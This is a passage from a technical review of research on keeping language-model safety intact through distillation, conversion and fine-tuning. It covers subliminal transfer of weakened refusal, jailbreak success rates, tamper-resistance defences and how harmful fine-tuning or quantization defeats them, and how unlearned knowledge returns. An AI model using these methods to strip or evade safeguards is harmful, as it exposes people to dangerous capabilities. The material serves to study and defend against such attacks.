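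A broader survey, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), had mixed results. It tested 32 open-weight models on five sets of harmful requests, with and without methods of getting around refusal. The R1 students were among the three least safe families, and the researchers conclude that simple distillation of reasoning leads to "a systematic degradation of safety alignment". In one test that supports this, they added text encouraging the model to comply, and the 70-billion-parameter R1 student answered 58.6 percent of AdvBench requests, compared with 7.9 percent for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In a similar test on SORRY-Bench, however, the R1 version of Qwen3-8B had the lower rate, at 9.0 percent compared with 16.1 percent for Qwen3-8B itself. The scoring also put reasoning models at a disadvantage against ordinary chat models, because it counted a reply as unsafe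 if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful.

### Traits that pass through harmless text

A student model can also pick up a weakness from text that shows no sign of it. In what researchers call subliminal learning, a model with an altered trait writes text on unrelated subjects, and a student trained on that text acquires part of the trait. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a teacher's weakened refusal passes to the student this way.

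They weakened refusal to different degrees in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and collected each weakened teacher's answers to harmless prompts. They then trained fresh copies of the same chat model on the answers. A control student learned from the unweakened teacher's answers to the same prompts. If $T$ and $S$ are the attack success rates of teacher and student, the share of the weakness that passes on is

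$$\tau=\frac{S_{\text{weakened}}-S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{weakened}}-T_{\text{original}}}$$

The table gives attack success rates in percent on 100 harmful prompts:

| Teacher's condition | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Slightly weakened | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Moderately weakened | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
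| Strongly weakened | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Most weakened | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

For the last Qwen student, $\tau$ is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. Llama students took on almost none of the teacher's weakness until the teacher had lost most of its refusals, and then they took on 25 to 32 percent of it. Qwen students took on a substantial share much earlier. With only 100 prompts, each figure is rough (the 60 percent could be anything from 50 to 69), but the largest increases are far too large to be chance.

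It is still unclear how hidden the signal is. A teacher that no longer refuses might also write in a more eager tone or give fewer warnings, and a student could learn from these visible habits. The researchers recommend repeating the experiment with teachers altered in a random direction, to check that the effect comes from the loss of refusal and not from altering the model in general. They also note earlier evidence that subliminal learning may fail between models with different bases. The finding therefore applies best to a company that distills a modified Llama into another Llama, which would not be protected by inspecting the training text.

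Training the control students on answers from an unweakened copy of the same model raised attack success by only 1 point for Llama-2 and 2 for Qwen2.5. Training on Alpaca's answers did far more damage to the same Llama-2 model in Qi and colleagues' 2023 tests. The tests and amounts of data differ, but the contrast suggests that a model keeps its refusals better when it trains on answers in its own style. That would be a reason to heal a converted model by distilling from the unconverted original.

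### Passing safety on deliberately

If a student model can inherit weak safety from its teacher, it might inherit strong safety too. SafeLM-1.7B is a small model whose developers built safety into pretraining by rewriting unsafe web pages as safer text, refusals and educational articles. It keeps its refusals unusually well through later fine-tuning but is much less capable than SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same design with ordinary training. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make SmolLM2's refusals as durable without making it less capable.

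They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at every position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}},\;y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The prompts $\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}$ came from SafeLM's own safety data. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the training text. A safe teacher seldom begins a harmful answer, so its text rarely shows the student how to recover from one. On-policy training teaches this recovery whenever the student itself begins a harmful answer. It therefore affects more than the first few tokens, where Qi, Panda and colleagues found that ordinary safety training has most of its effect.

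All versions also trained on the same instructions and refusals. Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned each one on mathematical problems and measured the average attack success rate on four tests:

| Version | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with safety training | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| SmolLM2 with ordinary safety training | 2.6 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
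| SmolLM2, on-policy, from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8 | 15.8 | 48.1 |
| SmolLM2, off-policy, from SafeLM | 0.3 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy, from SafeLM | 0.2 | 5.2 | 48.2 |

Used alone, neither the special teacher nor the on-policy method helped much after fine-tuning. Together, they cut attack success to about a third of its level with ordinary safety training, without reducing general ability. Before fine-tuning, all five versions refused almost everything, so a standard refusal test at release would not have revealed the difference.

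The method also worked on larger students from another family, though less well. After the same fine-tuning, attack success was 11.6 percent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 11.9 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 18.7 and 16.7 percent when the same models had ordinary safety training instead. These students divide text into tokens differently from SafeLM, so the researchers had to match up stretches of text before comparing probabilities. With a cruder matching method, attack success for the smaller Llama was 23.6 percent, higher than with ordinary safety training. The method also reduced attack success from 33.3 to 8.8 percent in a vision-language model fine-tuned on science questions. Shang and colleagues also used the approach to make the removal of dangerous knowledge last longer.

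Distillation mainly protects against accidental loss of safety training. When a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the distilled SmolLM2 was only slightly safer than the one with ordinary safety training, and when a fifth were harmful, it was no safer. SafeLM stayed much safer after the same fine-tuning, so distillation transferred only part of its durability. These results come from a single safety-pretrained teacher, because few such models exist.

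A student model can become safer without copying its teacher's excess caution. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes on-policy distillation from teachers altered to refuse nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless instructions. Each of the four students refused almost none of those instructions. However, the instructions were ordinary, and the students might still refuse harmless requests that look dangerous.

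### Copying a closed model through its interface

Shang and colleagues had SafeLM's weights, so they could compute its probabilities for any text, including text generated by their student models. Anyone can do the same with a released model, and its developer can neither see nor stop it. Someone who copies a closed model through its interface usually gets only finished text, and the provider can refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. These restrictions make the model's abilities harder to copy, but they also rule out the method that has worked best for passing on safety.

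The dispute about such copying began in earnest in February 2026 with Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It argued that American companies build safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development and cyberattacks, and that models built by such copying are "unlikely to retain those safeguards".

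This is probably right about Claude's own safeguards. Anthropic's account checks and filters run on its servers, so training on Claude's outputs cannot copy them. It can copy refusals, but according to Anthropic the campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, where few requests call for refusal. The student models were also built on other companies' base models, which makes subliminal transfer less likely. Even thousands of deliberately collected refusals might not have helped, as Zhang and colleagues found with o1-mini.

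The evidence does not support the stronger claim, also in Anthropic's post, that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". A developer can give a student its own safety training before or after distillation, and Anthropic published no refusal rates for any of the models concerned. Li and colleagues tested one model from an accused company, DeepSeek V3.2, which answered 1.7 percent of plain AdvBench requests, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.9 percent. When the researchers supplied the opening of a compliant reply, the rate rose to 59.6 percent for V3.2 and 3.5 percent for Claude. V3.2 therefore had safety training, but it was much easier to bypass than Claude's. It is unknown whether V3.2 learned anything from Claude, so its weakness can't be attributed to distillation.

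Distillation can weaken a student model's safeguards whether or not the copying was allowed. The students in Budathoki and colleagues' experiments lost refusals through distillation from openly released models. The concern about missing safeguards therefore applies equally to the many companies that distill with permission.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objects mainly to the term "distillation attack", which he argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* makes an ordinary technique sound criminal. His own team's Olmo models learned partly from other models, and he describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight ones. He would call the conduct Anthropic describes jailbreaking or abuse of an interface, and he supports efforts to stop it. He fears that loosely written rules would make it legally risky to use Chinese open-weight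 models, which academics and small companies depend on and could not immediately replace. His argument does not settle whether distilled models refuse less.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a legal reply published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that distillation through an interface is not theft of a model, because the copier never obtains the weights or code. Copyright and patent law fit poorly, and ordinary outputs are hard to call trade secrets when any customer can obtain them. The stronger legal case is against using false accounts and other ways of evading a ban, which may violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

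Sokhansanj considers the safety evidence too limited to justify tougher restrictions. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges, yet its models are among China's strongest, so distillation may contribute less to dangerous abilities than the accusations imply. He proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, study whether distillation "transfers or strips away safeguards" and whether existing open-weight models offer the same help.

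Such a study could use the same design as the experiments on open models. It would compare the same student model before distillation, after training on a closed model's answers, and after an equal amount of training on answers from other sources. Testing only different companies' finished models would not separate the effect of distillation from the effect of each company's own safety training.

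## Safeguards designed to resist modification

Most of the models discussed so far had ordinary safety training, which further training easily weakens. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences intended to last longer by making harmful retraining slow, expensive or self-defeating, without making the released model less useful. Complete protection is unrealistic because, as Casper and colleagues note, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

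### The main kinds of defence

One approach is to train the model against simulated tampering. The developer fine-tunes a copy on harmful answers, then adjusts the original so that it would still refuse after such an attack. PATCHER, a method from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), records the total change $\delta$ that a simulated attack makes to the weights $\theta$. It then trains the model to answer safely both with and without that change:

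$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

Some older methods simulate a new attack for every training step, which takes so much computation that the attacks have to be short. PATCHER reuses each simulated attack for many steps, so it can simulate longer ones. How well it works depends heavily on the attacker's data. After harmful fine-tuning on one dataset, a small Qwen model with PATCHER had an attack success rate of 18.2 percent, compared with 56.0 percent after ordinary safety training and 57.4 to 91.2 percent with three older defences. The 67.5 percent reduction that the paper highlights is the drop from 56.0 to 18.2 percent on this dataset. With another harmful dataset, the rate was 71.4 percent, compared with 76.1 percent after ordinary safety training.

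Other defences disturb the model's internal representations. RepNoise pushes the hidden states for harmful answers towards random noise, so that later training has less to build on. A further group tries to make harmful training ruin the model. A small training step of size $\eta$ on harmful answers changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about $-\eta\,g_h\cdot g_c$, where $g_h$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of the losses on harmful answers and on ordinary tasks. SEAM trains the two gradients to point in opposite directions, so that the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it learns to give harmful answers.

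*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveyed fifteen defences against modification and found that each protects only against limited attacks, such as small changes to the weights or a short simulated attack. The developer must set that limit before release, and an attacker can then decide how long to train.

### Results under tougher tests

Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps or examples of harmful fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defence tested by outside researchers withstood only several hundred steps. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

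Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to make such tests comparable. For each pairing of a model and an attack, they tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within their limit on lost ability. Without that limit, the search could favour models too damaged to be useful, as when Qwen3-8B's score on a knowledge and reasoning test fell from 59 to 18 percent.

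The researchers also rebuilt seven defences on three models. TAR, which trains against simulated attacks, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmfulness after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models. With four other defences, harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended figure on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' knowledge scores from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent, but harmfulness after tampering was at least 0.70.

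A version of TAR released by its developers did somewhat better. Its worst result was 0.12 below the undefended model's, but its knowledge score before any tampering was only 18 percent, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. TamperBench measures lost ability from the defended model's starting score, so its harmfulness figures don't reflect the ability lost when the defence was added.

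Defences may be more useful against mild tampering. Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker attack that used less training and only a small share of harmful data. When they tuned the settings of a defence called Booster against this attack, Qwen3-8B's post-attack harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, scores were still 0.82 or higher with every tuned defence they tested.

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps training. They applied six defences to each of four chat models, fine-tuned every defended model on harmful answers at three learning rates, and measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points during training. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

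| Model and defence (highest learning rate) | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Vaccine | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr-7B, CTRAP | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Zephyr-7B, VAA | at most 0.069 | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all six defences | not reported | 0.515–0.527 | not reported | not reported |
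| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | not reported | 0.528 | not reported | not reported |

Even a small increase counted as "more harmful at the end than at release", and the smallest was 0.022. VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness low throughout, but the defended model started out much less capable than the undefended one, which scored 0.664. The Llama-3.1 result is more informative, because all six defences made almost no difference by the end. Each run used a single random seed and the same harmful dataset, and the study did not include defences such as RepNoise that mainly disturb representations. It also did not directly test the proposed explanation that continued training moves the weights outside the region the defence protects.

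### One function, two learning speeds

A defence could instead try to slow all further training by changing how the weights express the model's function. A toy model with one input and two weights shows why this might work:

$$f(x)=a\,b\,x$$

The versions $a=1,\,b=1$ and $a=10,\,b=0.1$ both return $x$, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Suppose someone trains each version to return 2 when the input is 1, using the loss $\tfrac12(ab-2)^2$. One step of gradient descent with size $\eta$ gives

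$$a'=a+\eta\,(2-ab)\,b,\qquad b'=b+\eta\,(2-ab)\,a$$

If the step is small, the output changes by about $\eta\,(2-ab)(a^2+b^2)$. The last factor is 2 for the balanced version and about 100 for the unbalanced one.

| | $a=1,\;b=1$ | $a=10,\;b=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | 1 | 1 |
| After one step of size 0.01 | 1.02 | 2.00 |
| After one step of size 0.1 | 1.21 | 11.01 |

The unbalanced version learns much faster with the small step but overshoots the target with the larger one. Further steps of the larger size increase the error until training breaks down.

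The sum $a^2+b^2$ is also the greatest curvature of the loss at the target, or how sharply the loss bends there. Training stays stable near the target only if the step size is below 2 divided by this curvature, which is about 0.5 for the balanced version and 0.02 for the unbalanced one. Small steps don't matter in this toy model, but a real network has many other weights that usually learn with the same step size. If the loss has a curvature of 1 in another direction, one step of 0.5 halves the error there, while it takes about 34 steps of 0.02 to do the same. Making one direction very steep can therefore slow learning in all the others.

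### Controlling the speed of learning

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) turns this principle into a defence called SpecDef. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are the stretching factors. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few matrices by a huge number and adds layers that cancel the effect. The outputs stay the same apart from rounding error, but the loss becomes extremely steep. An attacker's training steps are then either too small to have any effect or large enough to wreck the model.

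Their main theorem links the weights to the steepness of the loss. If $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives and $\sigma_1$ denotes a matrix's largest singular value, then for a suitable weight matrix $W$

$$\sigma_1(H)\;\ge\;\kappa\,\sigma_1(W)$$

The factor $\kappa$ measures the influence of the rest of the network and how well its parts align with $W$. If $\kappa$ stays above zero, a developer can raise the maximum curvature as much as needed by increasing $\sigma_1(W)$.

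The link from curvature to training time is weaker. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, a classic result gives the number of steps that is always enough for the best standard method to bring the loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum:

$$k\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}}-1$$

Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta_*$ are the starting and best weights, and $L$ is an upper bound on the curvature. A larger $L$ increases the number of steps needed to guarantee success, but a particular attack may succeed in fewer. The theory therefore doesn't prove that every attack on a SpecDef model will be slow.

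Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained to suppress dangerous biological knowledge. They measured how many steps of retraining it took to raise the model's score on a test of that knowledge above 60 percent. Each of ten older defences failed at one or more learning rates. With TAR, the model still scored only 31 percent after 510 steps at the slowest rate, but it passed 60 percent after about 66 steps at the fastest, so testing at a single rate can mislead. With a strong enough multiplier, SpecDef models broke down within ten steps at every rate and never regained the knowledge. Before retraining, SpecDef changed scores on general ability tests by at most 1 point.

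A multiplier that is too weak can backfire, as the toy model suggests. In a test of refusal, undefended Llama-3.1-8B took 293 steps to pass the harmfulness threshold at the slowest learning rate. With the weakest SpecDef setting, the model either passed the threshold or broke after an average of 33 steps, and the average harmfulness score ended above it. At the strongest setting, every run broke the model, and harmfulness stayed below 0.05.

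SpecDef also blocks harmless training, so users can't adapt a protected model to their own tasks or heal it after a conversion, since healing is also training. The extra layers also make the model larger. When the researchers treated every layer of a 360-million-parameter model, it grew to 876 million parameters.

For standard networks with bounded inputs, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit while preserving the network's function. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough knowledge and computing power can undo any defence that relies on such changes. They therefore recommend the method for preventing accidental loss of safety training, but say it offers little protection against well-resourced attackers.

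### Missing information is no guarantee

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) proves that the absence of harmful information from a model cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery. The paper measures information by mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about another.

The toy model shows why. Suppose the harmful skill is to return $x$, where $x$ is either 1 or −1. The versions $a=0,\,b=1$ and $a=0,\,b=0$ both return 0 for every input, so their outputs contain no information about the right answer. From the first version, one gradient step of size 1 gives $a=1,\,b=1$, and the model has the skill. In the second, both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never recovers the skill, even though the two releases contain the same information.

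The general argument is similar. Let $\tau(\theta)$ be the number of training steps that a given attack needs to recover the skill from weights $\theta$. Suppose a developer guarantees at least $B(I)$ steps on the basis of the information $I$ alone. Rewriting the weights as $T_g(\theta)$ without changing the function leaves $I$ the same, so the guarantee also has to hold for the version that recovers fastest:

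$$B(I)\;\le\;\inf_g\,\tau\big(T_g(\theta)\big)$$

The proof rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that real models recover dangerous knowledge in one step. In the toy example, the input already contains the answer and the model only has to learn to pass it on, whereas a request to design a pathogen doesn't contain the design. Removing information can still slow an attack, but a guarantee would also have to limit how fast the model can learn.

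The effect of rewriting also appears in trained networks. Rosati and colleagues trained a small language model to lose a classification skill, then measured how long the model took to relearn it. Relearning took 280 steps from the original weights and 25 from rewritten weights that produced exactly the same outputs. This comparison used only one random seed, but a similar rewriting of a 6.9-billion-parameter model removed the apparent advantage of filtering its pretraining data.

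### What this means for conversion

A conversion also rewrites a model's weights, usually with some change to its outputs. If a defence depends on how the weights express a function, it may not survive, even when the person converting the model has no interest in removing it. Only part of this argument has a proof behind it:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Models with identical outputs can learn at different speeds | Proved, and observed in experiments |
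| A lack of harmful information at release does not by itself guarantee slow recovery | Proved |
| An attacker with enough resources can undo defences that rely only on steep curvature | Proved for standard networks under stated assumptions |
| Ordinary conversions weaken existing tamper-resistant models | Inference, largely untested |

Conversion could also make a model harder to retrain. For example, an engineer might turn a feed-forward layer into two identical experts with fixed routing weights $p_1$ and $p_2$ that sum to one. The layer's output stays the same, but each expert's gradient and its contribution to the output are both scaled by its routing weight. A small step of plain gradient descent therefore changes the layer's output by $p_1^2+p_2^2$ times as much as before. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, that factor is 0.58, so the layer learns more slowly. Conversion does not inherently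 favour the attacker, but it may change the strength of a defence measured on the original weights.

SpecDef leaves a model's outputs unchanged, so a student distilled from them learns the same things as it would from the undefended model and does not inherit the steepness of the teacher's loss. Rosati and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers with the resources to distil the model. Shang and colleagues found that some kinds of durability can pass to a student distilled from SafeLM, but SafeLM's behaviour, which the student imitated, already differed from that of an undefended model.

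Quantization seems to cause the opposite problem for SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues report that quantizing the defended model immediately destroyed its numerical stability, though they give no figures. Quantization is therefore not an easy way around the defence, but ordinary users also can't make the 4-bit copies that run on laptops.

### The missing tests of converted models

TamperBench tests fine-tuning and changes to hidden states, but not quantized, pruned, distilled or linearized versions of a defended model. Zloczower and colleagues tested only fine-tuning. The main exceptions come from research on unlearning (training that suppresses particular knowledge), where two benchmarks include 4-bit quantization. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve methods, including TAR, and counts quantization among the changes that might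 restore the suppressed knowledge. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) uses quantization mainly to check whether the measures of forgetting are reliable.

Quantization can reverse unlearning because rounding can erase small edits. On a grid with steps of 0.1, weights of 0.27 and 0.29 both round to 0.3, so an edit from one to the other disappears. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) estimates how many edits survive by counting the edits that are at least half a step in size. This is a rough guide, since an edit from 0.26 to 0.34 is larger than half a step but both values round to 0.3.

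*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) drew attention to how quantization in ordinary use can restore unlearned knowledge. Later results vary by method. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that knowledge partly returned at 4 bits with every gradient-based method tested. Models unlearned with *KUDA* (2026) showed no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, including on hazardous knowledge.

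Developers can also design for quantization from the start. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) flattens the loss on the forgotten material around the released weights, so rounding errors have less effect. This may be hard to combine with SpecDef, which protects a model by making its loss steep.

No benchmark appears to test pruned, distilled or linearized versions of a model with a tamper-resistant defence. A good one would compare each converted model with a control:

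| Version of the defended model | Possible failure | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 and 4 bits by several methods | Rounding erases the defence or breaks the model | The undefended model, quantized in the same way |
| Pruned and healed | Deleting layers or healing removes the defence | The unpruned defended model after the same healing |
| Distilled into a student | The student learns the answers but not the resistance | A student of the undefended model |
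| Linearized | The replaced layers contained part of the defence | The defended model with the same layers reset and retrained as ordinary attention |
| Rewritten without changing any output | Harmful retraining becomes faster | The defended model before rewriting |

Researchers should measure refusal, over-refusal and general ability straight after each conversion. They should then fine-tune every version on harmless and harmful data, try several learning rates and random seeds, and continue well past the point where the defence first seems to hold. They should set the limit on lost ability relative to the original undefended model, so that a defence can't score well by making the model useless. If an ordinary conversion breaks a defended model, they should report that in the benchmark as a drawback for users.

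The quantization tests would be the easiest to start with because the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Hossain and colleagues tested are already public. Researchers could quantize them and repeat the same fine-tuning without building new defences.

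## Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Safety training usually leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, so a conversion that weakens refusal can expose it. But rounding weights or deleting layers doesn't add knowledge. If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, it can get that knowledge only from further training, a teacher model that has it, or material in the prompt.

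Developers can keep such knowledge out of a release in two ways. Filtering removes documents about a dangerous subject from the pretraining data, so the model never reads them. Unlearning starts with a model that has already read them and trains it to stop using what it learned. Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

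The first term falls as the model gets worse on the material it should forget, and the second falls as it gets better on everything else. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Unlearning takes far less compute than repeating the pretraining, but it may leave the knowledge in the weights.

### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch with and without text about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their filter had two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents passed this stage. Documents with two or more blocked terms can go on to a small classifier, which judges whether they contain the unwanted knowledge or only mention something like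 a pathogen. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

The stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist caught. It removed 8.4 percent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in a short final phase with more scientific and instructional text. The weaker version used the classifier only in the final phase, where it removed 5.0 percent. Both versions therefore relied on the blocklist alone for most of the training data, and probably discarded a lot of harmless text about biology.

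Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. None had chat or safety training, so the tests measured knowledge rather than refusal. The main test, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons. A model can score 46 percent just by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

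In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models with circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's hidden states on dangerous subjects. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general knowledge or common sense. However, the unfiltered model was not an expert either. The researchers had trained it only until it scored 50 percent on the full WMDP-Bio test, 4 points more than a model would score by always picking the longest answer.

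The filtered models also withstood a long attempt to teach them the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject, more than ten times as much training as earlier defences had resisted. Each attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, so the result does not show what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Rosati and colleagues also proved that the absence of information from a model cannot guarantee that it will relearn that information slowly.

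Training on harmless text is closer to what happens in a conversion. When the researchers trained the models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Healing a converted, filtered model on ordinary text should therefore add little dangerous knowledge. However, *Deep Ignorance* did not test conversions, and a large unfiltered web corpus would include some of the documents the developer removed.

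Filtering does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model adds little. This argument is more convincing when the model is given a single abstract than when it can read dozens of papers at once and combine them.

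Adding documents with deliberately wrong biology to the final phase of training did not solve the problem either. The researchers expected this to make relearning harder, but it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that even wrong biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

### How rounding restores knowledge

Unlearning gives a conversion more to recover. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* examined models that had memorised either news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The researchers applied six unlearning methods and then quantized the results. With the four methods that protected the models' other abilities, the models kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they should have forgotten at full precision, and 83 percent at 4 bits. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched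 the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on text to keep | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original's outputs | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Preference training, with training on text to keep | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Preference training, staying close to the original's outputs | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
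| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

Gradient ascent makes the model less likely to produce the text it is meant to forget, and preference training treats that text as a bad answer. The last row is a control, a model that had never trained on the novels. Quantization did not help it recite them, so in the other models quantization must have uncovered something that unlearning had not removed.

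As noted earlier, rounding can erase the small edits that unlearning makes. The share it erases depends on the size of the steps. Suppose unlearning moves a weight by $\delta$, and the grid used for rounding has steps of size $\Delta$. If the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two grid points, the chance that the edit changes the rounded value is

$$P=\frac{|\delta|}{\Delta}\qquad\text{for }|\delta|\le\Delta$$

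On the paper's grid, a 4-bit step is 16 times as large as an 8-bit step. An edit of a hundredth of a 4-bit step would therefore change the rounded value of 16 percent of the edited weights at 8 bits, but only 1 percent at 4 bits. The other 99 percent would round to the same 4-bit values as in the original model, from before the text was unlearned. Each weight that does change moves by a whole 4-bit step, which may help explain why some of the unlearning survives.

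Developers keep unlearning edits small to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. The learning rates in three standard unlearning tests were at most $10^{-5}$, a thirtieth of the peak rate in Llama 3 8B's original training. GPTQ and AWQ, two more sophisticated rounding methods, restored about as much of the forgotten news articles as simple rounding did, probably because their calibration text is unrelated to the forgotten material.

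For one method, the paper reports that the model recovered 89 percent of its knowledge of the novels. This compares the model's score of 75.6 with the 85.3 of an equally quantized original, and the figure falls to 76 percent when the original is at full precision. The models had learned the texts through fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over exactly to hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

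The researchers tried to fix this by making larger edits, but only to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. Combined with preference training and text the model was meant to retain, this lowered the 4-bit model's score on the novels from 66.0 to 0.0. With one form of gradient ascent, it also wiped out the full-precision model's scores for truthfulness and factual knowledge. The method was very sensitive to its settings.

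Later work has confirmed the problem and reduced it. *QUAIL* (2026) found recovery of more than 80 percent in some settings. Its method trains for a wider gap between the model's raw scores so that the change in behaviour survives rounding. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* made the forgetting much more robust by disturbing only about 0.1 percent of the weights during unlearning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method keeps memorisation low at 4 bits. This is true of word-for-word recall, but the model's score on questions about the forgotten news articles rose by 9.4 points, to 28.8. A developer who relies on unlearning still has to test both the original and the 4-bit copy.

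### Why a fresh student forgets better

Distillation can have the opposite effect. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether perfect unlearning, judged by a model's outputs, would be enough to remove a skill. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and treated Korean as the skill to remove. To represent perfect unlearning, they trained an "oracle" model on the English text alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's next-token probabilities in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights.

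Both students came to match the oracle almost perfectly. The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had started as the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle, while the fresh student relearned it at about the oracle's speed. An arithmetic experiment that aimed to remove multiplication and division gave the same result.

The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference came from their starting weights. The bilingual student could match the oracle just by no longer producing Korean. Once it did, the KL loss no longer changed its weights, so anything in them that could still produce Korean stayed there, and later training could quickly reconnect it. The fresh student started with no Korean ability to reconnect, and training on the oracle's outputs didn't teach it any.

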